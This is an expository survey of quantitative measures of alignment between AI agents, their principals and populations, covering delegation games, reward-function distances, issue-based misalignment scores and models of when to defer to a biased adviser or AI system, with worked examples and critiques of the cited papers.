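In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road. If both cars take the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. The passengers have their own views about speed and comfort.

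| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it. The passengers then get 2 and 3. Both would have preferred the first car to take the beach road and the second the autobahn, which would have given them 4 and 6. This happens partly because the first car doesn't share its passenger's liking for the beach. But the cars also do badly as a pair by their own payoffs, which total 6 when both take the autobahn and 8 when they take different roads.

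### Five requirements

Sourbut and colleagues use the average payoff of a group as its welfare. A group's ideal welfare is what it would have if every member could get their best payoff at once, which may be impossible. They require the following of their measures:

1. The four measures can take any combination of values.
2. Individual alignment, between an agent and its principal, is 1 only if their preferences are identical and 0 only if they are opposite. Collective alignment, among several players, is 1 only if all their preferences are identical.
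3. Fully capable agents achieve the highest welfare available to them. If each is also fully aligned with its principal, the principals achieve their highest welfare too.
4. If the players in a group are fully aligned, the highest welfare they can attain is the ideal.
5. Individual measures depend only on each player's preferences, and not on the scale of the payoffs. Collective measures may also depend on how the group's welfare ranks the outcomes.

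The last requirement is weaker for groups because doubling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total payoff. Only the individual measures must not depend on any comparison between players.

### Individual alignment

To compare an agent with its principal, one first removes the arbitrary zero point and unit from each set of payoffs:

1. Subtract the player's average payoff from each of their payoffs.
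2. Divide the results by their Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This length is the player's magnitude.
3. Find the Euclidean distance between the agent's rescaled payoffs and the principal's. It is 0 for identical preferences and 2 for opposite ones.
4. Halve the distance and subtract it from 1.

If v and v̂ are the rescaled payoffs of the agent and the principal, individual alignment is

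IA = 1 − ½‖v̂ − v‖

Both v and v̂ have length 1, and multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products gives the payoff correlation r. The squared distance between them is therefore 1 + 1 − 2r, so

IA = 1 − √((1 − r)/2)

The first car's payoffs differ from their average by 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, and its passenger's payoffs differ from theirs by −1, 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between these two sets of differences is −0.16, and the alignment is 0.24. For the second car and its passenger, the correlation is 0.98 and the alignment is 0.90.

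With these choices, individual alignment ranks pairs exactly as r does and, like r, depends on how much weight each outcome gets. But its scale is different: uncorrelated payoffs score 0.29, and a score of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues allow other ways of centring the payoffs and measuring distance. Their worked example uses the largest difference in any single cell, which simplifies the arithmetic and gives the cars alignments of 1/3 and 5/6. But this distance violates the second requirement. Suppose one player's rescaled payoffs for three outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, and another's are 1, 1 and −1. The largest difference is 2, so their alignment is 0. Yet their preferences aren't opposite, because the first player prefers the second outcome to the first, while the second player is indifferent between them. With the Euclidean distance, alignment is 0 only when preferences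 are exactly opposite.

### The same formula for reward functions

The expression √((1 − r)/2) is also central to EPIC, a distance that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A reward function scores each step a learning agent takes, based on the state, the action and the state that follows. Designers often have to learn this function from data about what people want, and then need to know how far it is from the right one.

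A common way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does, but this can miss a serious error. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

EPIC compares the reward functions themselves. It first removes potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the agent's discount factor. These additions cancel out over time, so they do not change which behaviour is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two corrected reward functions over a chosen distribution of steps, and converts it to a distance with the formula above.

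Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees a small loss from optimising the wrong reward, provided the chosen distribution covers the steps that the trained agents take. The loss can also be small when the distance is large. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all behaviour earns the same on average, so even optimising the opposite reward function loses nothing.

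Later researchers made the distance depend on the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. Its distance, DARD, accounts for which steps can follow which but keeps EPIC's correlation formula.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is spread over the possible next states, as long as its average is the same. These distances are 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies (complete rules for choosing actions) in the same order. They also give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range of returns available in the environment. EPIC gives neither bound for loss measured this way.

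Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. With the Euclidean norm, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Using sums of absolute differences instead raised the correlation for STARC to 0.873, while one combination of norms lowered it for EPIC to 0.052. The choice of norm in a measure of individual alignment can therefore determine whether the measure predicts loss.

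Estimating a distance from samples is also difficult. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, though the true distance was 0. Their estimates still ranked the four alternatives they tested in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the case where the data cover few of the possible steps. Intermediate values can also be misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated reward functions at a distance of about 0.5, but half the Euclidean distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is about 0.71.

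All these distances are for a single agent, and Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work. The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff seems to be the counterpart of shaping in games, but removing it would remove the harm that a defector does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues remove only the zero point and the unit, so their measure keeps this harm.

### Collective alignment

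To measure alignment within a group, Sourbut and colleagues compare each player with an imaginary one who wants only the highest total payoff. Let mᵢ be player i's magnitude, M the sum of all the magnitudes, and vᵢ the player's rescaled payoffs. The imaginary player's payoffs are μ = Σmᵢvᵢ/M, and collective alignment is

CA = 1 − Σ(mᵢ/M)‖μ − vᵢ‖

If two players have equal magnitudes, μ is the midpoint of v₁ and v₂. Each vector is ‖v₁ − v₂‖/2 from μ, so collective alignment is again 1 − √((1 − r)/2). It is 0.08 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.28 for the stag hunt, 0 for matching pennies, 1 for pure coordination and 0.35 for the two cars.

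Larger groups tend to score lower. If n players have equal magnitudes and every pair has the same correlation r, then

CA = 1 − √((1 − r)(n − 1)/n)

Two players with unrelated payoffs score 0.29, but ten score only 0.05. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how close each player is to the group as a whole, because the total reflects any one player's preferences less as the group grows. The formula also handles three players better than an average of pairwise correlations does. With three players, that average cannot fall below −1/2, the value at which collective alignment is 0.

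When two players have different magnitudes, with shares w₁ and w₂ of the sum, the formula becomes

CA = 1 − 4w₁w₂√((1 − r)/2)

Doubling one player's payoffs in matching pennies therefore raises collective alignment from 0 to 0.11, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 0.96. The players' preferences are still completely opposed, but at 100 times the original payoffs, one player accounts for almost all of the total. If the larger numbers reflect larger stakes, a high score correctly indicates that the pair can get close to its ideal welfare. Even then, the score is not evidence that the two players want similar things.

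### Capabilities

An agent's individual capability is Kosoy's score applied to the agent's own payoff instead of someone else's. It ranges from 0, for the worst response to what the others do, to 1, for the best response, such as a car taking the autobahn.

Collective capability is about how far the agents get beyond what selfish play would give them. Let w₀ be the lowest welfare in any equilibrium of the agents' game, and w* the highest they can attain together. For agents who are individually perfect, collective capability CC is the share of the gap between w₀ and w* that they close. If they fall short individually by amounts ε, the starting point becomes wε, the lowest welfare in any outcome where nobody falls further short than that. Agents with collective capability CC then achieve at least

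wε + CC(w* − w₀)

In the stag hunt, the worst equilibrium gives each hunter 2 and the best outcome gives each 4. Collective capability is 0 for two hunters who go after hares and 1 for two who share a stag. Both pairs have a collective alignment of 0.28, so only capability distinguishes them. In matching pennies, collective capability is undefined because the worst equilibrium and the best outcome have the same total payoff.

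Sourbut and colleagues avoid treating communication and promises as extra moves in a larger game, because that would make agents look better aligned when they are only better at cooperating. For example, agents who can make binding promises would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The definitions of individual and collective capability conflict if we apply both to the same behaviour. An agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is choosing its worst response, so its individual capability is 0, even though mutual cooperation gives the pair a collective capability of 1. Sourbut and colleagues estimate the two capabilities from separate observations of the agents acting alone and acting together, so individual capability describes how well an agent does when left to itself.

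### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits the principals' loss, meaning the difference between their highest attainable welfare ŵ* and what they actually get, ŵ. Hats mark the principals' quantities, and n is the number of principals. With the Euclidean norm,

ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4/n)Σm̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + q[(w₀ − wε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term on the right is the loss from agents who want something different from their principals. A given misalignment adds more to this term when the principal's payoffs have a larger magnitude. The term in square brackets is the agents' own loss of welfare from individual mistakes and poor cooperation. The factor q converts this loss to the principals' scale. It lies between the smallest and largest ratio of a principal's magnitude to their agent's.

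The remainder R arises when these ratios differ. Suppose the principals' payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma and each agent has exactly its own principal's preferences, but the row agent's payoffs are twice as large as its principal's. The agents' total is 9 if both cooperate and 10 if the row agent defects while the column agent cooperates. Agents that work together perfectly maximize their own total, so they choose the second outcome, and the principals get 5 in total instead of 6. The third requirement therefore holds only in part. If the agents are fully aligned with their principals and fully capable, they are guaranteed to reach an outcome that they cannot improve for one principal without harming another. Guaranteeing the highest total welfare for the principals also requires the ratios to be equal.

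Sourbut and colleagues argue that adding up AI agents' payoffs can be meaningful even if those payoffs have no connection with well-being. Apart from some special cases, any outcome that leaves no room for mutual gains maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' payoffs. The magnitudes of the payoffs can therefore describe the trade-offs the agents make between one another, whether or not those trade-offs are fair.

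For the two cars in equilibrium, the misalignment term is 3.0 and the other terms add up to 1.3, so the theorem allows an average loss of up to 4.3 per passenger. The actual loss is 2.5. The worst outcome in the table, with both cars on the beach road, has a loss of 3.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out any outcome here.

The example also shows that better cooperation between agents may guarantee little for their principals. If the cars cooperate perfectly, they take different roads, and their payoffs add up to 8 whichever car goes to the beach. But the passengers get 10 in total if the first car goes there and 6 if the second does.

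### The gap between ideal and attainable welfare

Collective alignment has a bound of its own. If w₊ is a group's ideal welfare, then with the Euclidean norm

w₊ − w* ≤ (M/n)(1 − CA)

The left side, multiplied by n, is the gap that Stavrianos used to measure conflict of interest. The bound applies to both the agents and the principals.

| Players | r | Collective alignment | Actual gap | Largest gap allowed |
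|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.69 | 0.08 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stag hunt | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pure coordination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The two cars | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2 | 2.8 |
| The two passengers | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.1 |

High collective alignment guarantees that the best attainable outcome is close to ideal, but low collective alignment doesn't imply that it is far from ideal. The hunters can both get their best payoff at once, and so can the passengers, although neither pair is fully aligned. Axelrod's measure captures this possibility, but payoff correlation and collective alignment do not.

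### Two ways to fail

Principals can do badly even when each has perfect control of its agent. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T is 1, R is 1 − x/2, P is x/2 and S is 0. Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays a best response, so both defect. If x is 0.02, each principal gets 0.01 instead of the 0.99 that mutual cooperation would give. The loss is 98 per cent of the range between the worst and best payoffs, and it approaches 100 per cent as x shrinks to zero.

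In any symmetric dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, the share lost in this way is (R − P)/(T − S), which is Rapoport and Chammah's index. Agents who always defect therefore lose the largest share in the dilemmas with the highest index, where people in experiments by Gächter and colleagues tended to cooperate most.

The second result shows that conflict between the principals does not explain such losses in general, though it might explain this one, where their collective alignment is only about 0.29. The result uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two travellers have lost identical luggage and each names a value for it. In the usual version, the claims are whole numbers from 2 to 100. The airline pays both travellers the lower claim, but adds 2 for whoever made it and deducts 2 from the other. If both claim the same amount, both receive it.

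The travellers' payoffs rise and fall together except for this small transfer. Their correlation is 0.986 and collective alignment is 0.92. But if both claim 100, either could get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The same reasoning applies to every claim above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Each then gets 2 when both could have had 100, a loss of 97 per cent of the range. With claims up to 1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.99 and the loss to 99.7 per cent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches 100 per cent.

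This is consistent with the bound on the gap, since the ideal payoff of 101 is only slightly more than the attainable 100, as high alignment implies. But no payoff correlation below 1 ensures that selfish agents will reach the attainable outcome. Whether they do depends on what each can gain by changing strategy alone, and a gain of 1 at each step is enough to take them all the way down.

Small individual errors can be just as harmful. Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents who are slightly less than perfectly rational can end up close to their worst payoffs, even in a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone their best. This can happen because an agent's capability is measured relative to the options the other players leave open. If their mistakes leave it with almost nothing to gain, it still scores 0.9 for getting 90 per cent of what remains.

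### Experiments with random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested how the four measures affect the principals' welfare in simulated games. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes, adjusting the payoffs to produce the required alignment. They then found all outcomes that agents with the given capabilities might reach and averaged the principals' welfare over them. They considered only pure strategies, because no practical method exists for finding all approximate equilibria in mixed strategies.

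Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when everything else was favourable. The general pattern held in games with 100 and 1,000 outcomes and with other values for the fixed measures, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed values were low.

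Another set of 100,000 simulated games varied the ratios between the principals' magnitudes and the agents'. When the ratios were unequal, principals could lose welfare even if every agent was fully aligned with its principal and the agents achieved their highest total welfare.

In these experiments, the capability scores determined which outcomes were possible, and no agent learned or chose anything. The results therefore show how the measures combine on average, but not whether agents with those scores would behave this way in practice.

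### Inferring the measures from data

In practice, nobody has the complete payoff tables. Sourbut and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes, assuming they could observe both the agents' and the principals' payoffs in each. They used 100 random games of each of several sizes, from ten to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to infer than capabilities, because they could apply its formulas directly to the sampled outcomes.

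Judging agents' capability requires knowing what they could have achieved, which they may never show. Sourbut and colleagues assume that no payoff is negative and that the observations include every outcome the agents might produce, both alone and together. The lowest welfare observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest, is then an upper limit on their collective capability. For individual capability, they take the lowest ratio of an agent's payoff to the best payoff it has been observed to get against the same choices by the others.

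These estimates assume that agents with low capability sometimes do well. Two hunters who always hunt hares get the same welfare every time, so the ratio is 1, although their collective capability is 0. An evaluator who has never seen them catch a stag cannot tell from their record that higher welfare is possible.

Alignment is also easier to infer when the payoffs are available to compare. A person can rate outcomes, at least roughly, but an AI agent's payoffs usually have to be inferred from its choices. A poor choice may come from a different aim or from a lack of skill. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) therefore treats both alignment and capability as uncertain when someone is deciding whether to delegate.

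## Misalignment in populations of people and AI systems

The measures for delegation games require each agent's payoffs, which an evaluator can rarely observe. An evaluator can more easily ask what each agent wants on a particular issue and whether two agents can both get it. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment on an issue as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population have conflicting goals. The population can consist of people, AI systems or both.

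### A measure of public controversy

The model is based on one from research on controversy. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, measured the "contention" of a topic by the probability that two randomly chosen people take conflicting stances on it. If shares p and q of the population hold two opposing stances, this probability is 2pq. They doubled it so that an even split scores 1. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, contention was 1.00 across the United Kingdom, where 51.9 per cent voted to leave, but 0.16 in Gibraltar, where 95.9 per cent voted to remain.

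People without a stance conflict with nobody, so including them in the population lowers contention. In the 2016 US presidential election, contention between the two main candidates was 0.89 among those who voted, but 0.31 among all eligible voters, 41 per cent of whom didn't vote.

*RedactionBench* (2026) traces the underlying statistic to Joseph Fleiss's 1971 work and uses it to measure disagreement among people deciding what to redact. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) applies it to people who rate language model output. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) uses contention in an audit of Delphi, an AI system that makes moral judgements, to identify divisive political issues.

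### Ten agents with three goals

Suppose ten agents have plans for the same plot of land. Five want a park, three want a car park and two want houses. Of the 45 possible pairs, 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 31 want different things, so misalignment is 31/45, or 0.69. In general, if nᵢ of the n agents hold goal i and all the goals are incompatible,

misalignment = 2Σnᵢnⱼ / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different goals. If the two who want houses lose interest, only 15 pairs conflict and the score falls to 0.33.

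Goals can also conflict partially. Each pair of goals has a conflict score c between 0 and 1, the probability that they are incompatible. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan had already allowed stances to conflict partially in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*. If a park and a car park could probably share the site, their c might be 0.2. The 15 pairs of agents who disagree about them then count as 15 × 0.2 = 3, and misalignment drops to 19/45, or 0.42.

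Conflict scores also avoid the problem that duplicate choices cause for payoff correlation. If some of the five want a park with oaks and the others want one with beeches, we can treat these as two goals with a c of 0 between them, and the score stays the same.

### The ceiling for small groups

Kierans and colleagues give (k − 1)/k as the upper bound on misalignment for k goals, which is 2/3 for three goals. The ten agents' score exceeds this bound, and a more even split of 4, 3 and 3 would score 0.73. Two agents with incompatible goals score 1, although the bound for two goals is 1/2.

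The proof in the same paper contains the correct maximum. If n agents are evenly divided among k goals, each agent disagrees with n − n/k of the n − 1 others. The score is therefore

n(k − 1) / k(n − 1)

which is always above (k − 1)/k and approaches it only as the population grows.

| Number of agents | Highest score with two goals | Highest score with three goals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
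| 12 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 0.502 | 0.669 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The bound is exact in the model of controversy because Dori-Hacohen and colleagues allowed the same person to be drawn twice. The ten agents would score 62/100 if drawn that way. Kierans and colleagues draw two different agents but keep the bound from the earlier model.

A score above the bound can still be a good estimate. For two options, *RedactionBench* notes that the share of disagreeing pairs in a sample is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a random pair disagrees in a large population. If the ten agents are a random sample, 0.69 is a reasonable estimate even though the whole population cannot score above 0.67.

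The bound also affects what a high score means. A large population split into two equal, completely hostile camps scores only 0.5, because half of all pairs are in the same camp. Three agents who each want the only free seat score 1. Goals conflict when they can't be achieved together, so any number of agents can be in full conflict. By contrast, the average payoff correlation of three players can't fall below −1/2.

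### Several issues at once

Two agents can agree on one issue and disagree on another, which Kierans and colleagues call the "strange bedfellows" effect. To combine issues, they give each agent a weight between 0 and 1 on each issue for how much the agent cares about it. For each issue, they multiply every pair's conflict score by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' weights, and average over all pairs. They then average over the issues.

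The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights. It reduces the effect of an issue that matters a lot to one agent and little to the other. With weights of 1 and 0.25, a full conflict counts as 0.5. If one agent doesn't care about the issue at all, the conflict counts as 0, however much the other cares.

Kierans and colleagues explored the formula with five sets of simulations. In the first, agents picked one of three incompatible goals at random on each issue. Scores varied widely in small populations but settled in large ones at a level that did not depend on the number of issues. In the second, scores rose with the number of goals, approaching 0.5 with two goals and 0.75 with four.

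These simulations show an average score, although Kierans and colleagues regard them as confirming the upper bound. Two agents who choose at random among three goals differ with probability 2/3, so the expected score is 2/3 in a population of any size. Individual runs can exceed this average. With only two agents, the score is 1 in two thirds of runs and 0 in the rest.

The third set lowered the weight that one group gave to one issue. With two goals, a weight of 0 removes all misalignment on that issue. With four goals, the other three groups still conflict with one another, so about half of the original 0.75 remains. The fourth set divided 1,000 agents among the goals in different proportions, and scores were highest at an even split. The exact value for two goals is 0.5005, which is above the stated bound but indistinguishable from it on a graph. The fifth set varied the conflict scores,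 and only their average across issues mattered.

All of these results follow from the formula, because the simulated agents hold goals but never act on them. The closest thing to a predictive test is in the earlier work on controversy, where Jang and colleagues estimated conflict between Wikipedia's editors and used it to rank articles by how controversial they were. The ranking put a controversial article above an uncontroversial one 64.9 per cent of the time, the same as an existing method, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accounting for the number of editors who had worked on each article raised the ranking's score to 66.0 per cent.

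### A shop and its recommender system

The first case study by Kierans and colleagues has three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price and the retailer wants profit. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases and the retailer wants to clear its stock. The recommender tries to maximise the value of the basket in both cases.

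The customer's weights are 0.8 for groceries and 0.6 for household goods, the retailer's are 0.9 and 0.7, and the recommender's are both 1.

| Pair | Conflict over groceries | Weighted | Conflict over household goods | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
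| Average | | 0.09 | | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26, the average of 0.09 and 0.42. The separate scores are more useful because they show that the recommender suits the customer when it suggests the usual groceries but not when it promotes holiday decorations late at night. The scores for each pair are more useful still, because they show that the recommender is also somewhat misaligned with the retailer that runs it, which has to refund customers who regret their purchases.

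Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict scores and weights themselves, so the match they note between their results and intuition is not independent evidence for the model.

### A self-driving car and a pedestrian

The second case study uses a scenario from the driving simulator CARLA in which a self-driving car unexpectedly meets a pedestrian and has to make an emergency manoeuvre. The eight issues are events that the simulator penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian, hitting another vehicle or running a red light. Kierans and colleagues based the car's weights on these penalties and estimated the pedestrian's weights. Avoiding a collision with the pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian. Keeping to an appropriate speed has a weight of 0.30 for the car and 0.01 for the pedestrian.

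They then simulated populations of 1,000 cars and pedestrians in different proportions. Misalignment was highest when the two groups were the same size, but it was low at almost every proportion, even with every conflict score set to 1. The weights imply a peak of about 0.11, compared with 0.50 if every weight were 1.

The score is low partly because it is averaged across issues. The peak for pedestrian collisions alone is 0.35, and including the seven less important issues reduces it by more than two thirds. Adding an issue that nobody cares about would reduce it further. Kierans and colleagues tried making each agent's weights add up to 1, but found that the scores then depended more on the number of issues than on the agents' priorities. Dividing by the total weight of the issues instead of their number would avoid the dilution.

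The number of issues also depends partly on how they are described. For someone who wants to eat a cookie but also avoid sugar, Kierans and colleagues suggest splitting the question into two issues, one about sugar and one about the experience of eating a cookie. The split lets each person have a single goal per issue, but it also changes the average.

A more basic difficulty is that the car and the pedestrian both want to avoid a collision. Kierans and colleagues assume that the two may disagree about how to avoid it. But they could also collide because they fail to coordinate, even though their goals don't conflict. For example, the pedestrian might step back just as the car swerves to pass behind them.

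### Goals instead of payoffs

Replacing payoffs with goals makes the model easy to apply. Researchers can survey people about what they want on many issues, but filling in a payoff table for a whole population would be impossible. The model also doesn't require a common unit of payoff, although a weight of 0.8 must mean the same for a customer as for a recommender system.

This limitation is clearest with two agents, one issue and full weights, where the score equals the conflict score someone entered. That score should be 1 for matching pennies and 0 for pure coordination. In the stag hunt, both hunters want the stag, so 0 seems right, although they may still end up with hares. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no obvious value, because the model has no rule for turning a mixture of shared and conflicting interests into a number.

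The model has no strategies, so it also can't be used to predict what anyone will do. Collective alignment, which measures the distance between players' utilities, at least limits how far the best attainable outcome can be from the ideal, but a misalignment score of 0.42 implies no such limit.

The model also treats all agents as equally powerful. Suppose 1,000 people agree on an issue and one AI system has a goal that conflicts with theirs. Of the 500,500 pairs, 1,000 conflict, so misalignment is 0.002, whether the system controls a thermostat or the power grid. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out power. They mention that one could make some agents more likely to be drawn, but advise against it because they want the model to help align AI more fairly. That is a good reason not to give powerful people's wishes more weight, but leaving out power makes the score a poor measure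 of danger.

One proposed policy would require new AI models to reach certain alignment scores. But a developer could improve an overall score by adding issues on which everyone agrees. A rule that set a separate limit for each issue and each affected group would be harder to manipulate.

### Misalignment without conflicting goals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes three causes of misalignment: the system's objective, the information available to the people it serves, and whose interests count. The population model covers the first and makes the third explicit, since one has to state which agents are in the population. It leaves out the second, though even a system with exactly the right objective can serve people badly if they can't check what it does.

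"Misalignment" can also mean a mismatch between players' views of the game they are in, as in *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025). Each player has a private version of the payoff table, and a program searches for versions in which a surprising choice would make sense. This approach keeps the payoffs and strategies, so it can offer explanations of behaviour, for example that players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they also value each other's gains.

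Kierans and colleagues describe their score as a snapshot, which one can repeat to track changes. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, argue that interaction between agents is itself a source of misalignment, and call for measures designed for it. In their example, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company share the goal of delivering aid after an earthquake, but disagree about who should get it first and at what cost. An issue-by-issue score would capture these disagreements, but not how the agents' goals might shift as they negotiate.

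*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much communication agents need to reach approximate agreement on several objectives. Two populations with the same misalignment score could need very different amounts of communication.

Agreement among AI agents can also be a problem. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of one language model repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what the others had chosen. Groups that tended towards one opinion from a balanced start could instead end up supporting the other. If such a group becomes unanimous, its misalignment score is 0 whichever opinion it has adopted. The score is above 0 only if the population being scored includes someone who disagrees. For 20 AI agents who all hold one opinion and 20 people who all hold the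 other, the score is 0.51.

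## Payoff differences and deference to an AI system

Deference means leaving a choice to another agent instead of making or checking it oneself. Whether it is wise to defer to an AI system depends on how the system's payoffs differ from the person's and on how well the person could choose alone. A misalignment score is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether to defer.

### An expert with a known bias

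The client and the adviser from the discussion of signalling are a simple case. Only the adviser knows the client's best investment x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser prefers x + b, and the client's loss is the squared distance between the investment and x.

If the client lets the adviser choose, the investment is always too high by b, so the loss is b². If the client decides alone, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is the variance of x, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating is better if b is below 1/√12, or about 0.29.

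This threshold is the standard deviation of x, so it measures the client's uncertainty about x. If the client already knows that x lies within a range of width 0.2, the loss from deciding alone is only 0.003 and the threshold drops to 0.06. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 is worth deferring to under the original threshold but not under the lower one, although nobody's preferences have changed. Errors in the adviser's estimates of x also lower the threshold. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, they add 0.04 to the loss from delegating and lower the original threshold to 0.21.

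The client could also ask for advice and then decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, the most informative messages with N intervals leave an average loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², the loss from delegating, so delegating is better whenever the adviser can communicate anything useful. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

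A cap on investment that the client fixes in advance works better than a veto here. The adviser may choose any investment up to the cap, so it picks x + b when that is below the cap and the cap otherwise. A cap of 1 − b minimizes the client's average loss, which is then b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss if the adviser chooses freely | Loss with a cap of 1 − b | Loss with the most informative messages | Loss if the client decides alone |
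|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With the cap, some delegation is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. The client knows that the adviser always errs upwards, so the cap can block the choices where the bias does the most harm.

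If the client doesn't know the adviser's bias b, the expected loss from delegating is the average of b², which can be large even when the average of b is small. Suppose an adviser has no bias with probability 3/4 and a bias of 0.6 with probability 1/4. The average bias is 0.15, about half the threshold, but the expected loss from delegating is 0.09. This is more than the expected loss from deciding alone, so the client should not delegate. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias is uncertain and found that, contrary to Dessein's result, a decision maker may then prefer communication to delegation.

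### A limit on the largest difference in reward

An AI system's payoffs rarely differ from a person's by a simple shift. A more general approach is to limit how far the two can differ in any situation. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a result under such a limit for an AI that can either act alone or ask a person first. They assume that each party's reward at every step is within κ of a shared reward, and that both parties discount future rewards by a factor of γ per step.

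1. A difference of κ at every step adds up to at most κ + γκ + γ²κ + …, which is κ/(1 − γ). Each party's total is therefore within κ/(1 − γ) of the shared total, whatever the two of them do.
2. Suppose the AI changes its behaviour and its own total does not fall. The shared total can then fall by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), because it may differ from the AI's total by κ/(1 − γ) both before and after the change.
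3. For the same reason, the person's total can fall by up to 2κ/(1 − γ) more than the shared total does.

A change that benefits the AI therefore reduces the person's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). If κ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible loss is 4. If the shared reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the highest possible shared total is 100.

A loss of this size can occur. Suppose the shared reward falls from 0.50 to 0.48 at every step. The AI's reward goes from 0.01 below the shared reward to 0.01 above it, and the person's goes from 0.01 above to 0.01 below. The AI still gets 0.49 per step, while the person's reward falls from 0.51 to 0.47.

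Overman and Bayati state the result for an AI that stops asking in one situation, but the proof works for any change in its behaviour, which makes the result more useful for deference. The person's total loss from a series of changes stays within the same limit, because going from the original behaviour to the final one is itself a change that benefits the AI. If the AI does whatever is best for itself, the person ends up at most 4κ/(1 − γ) below the best total they could have had.

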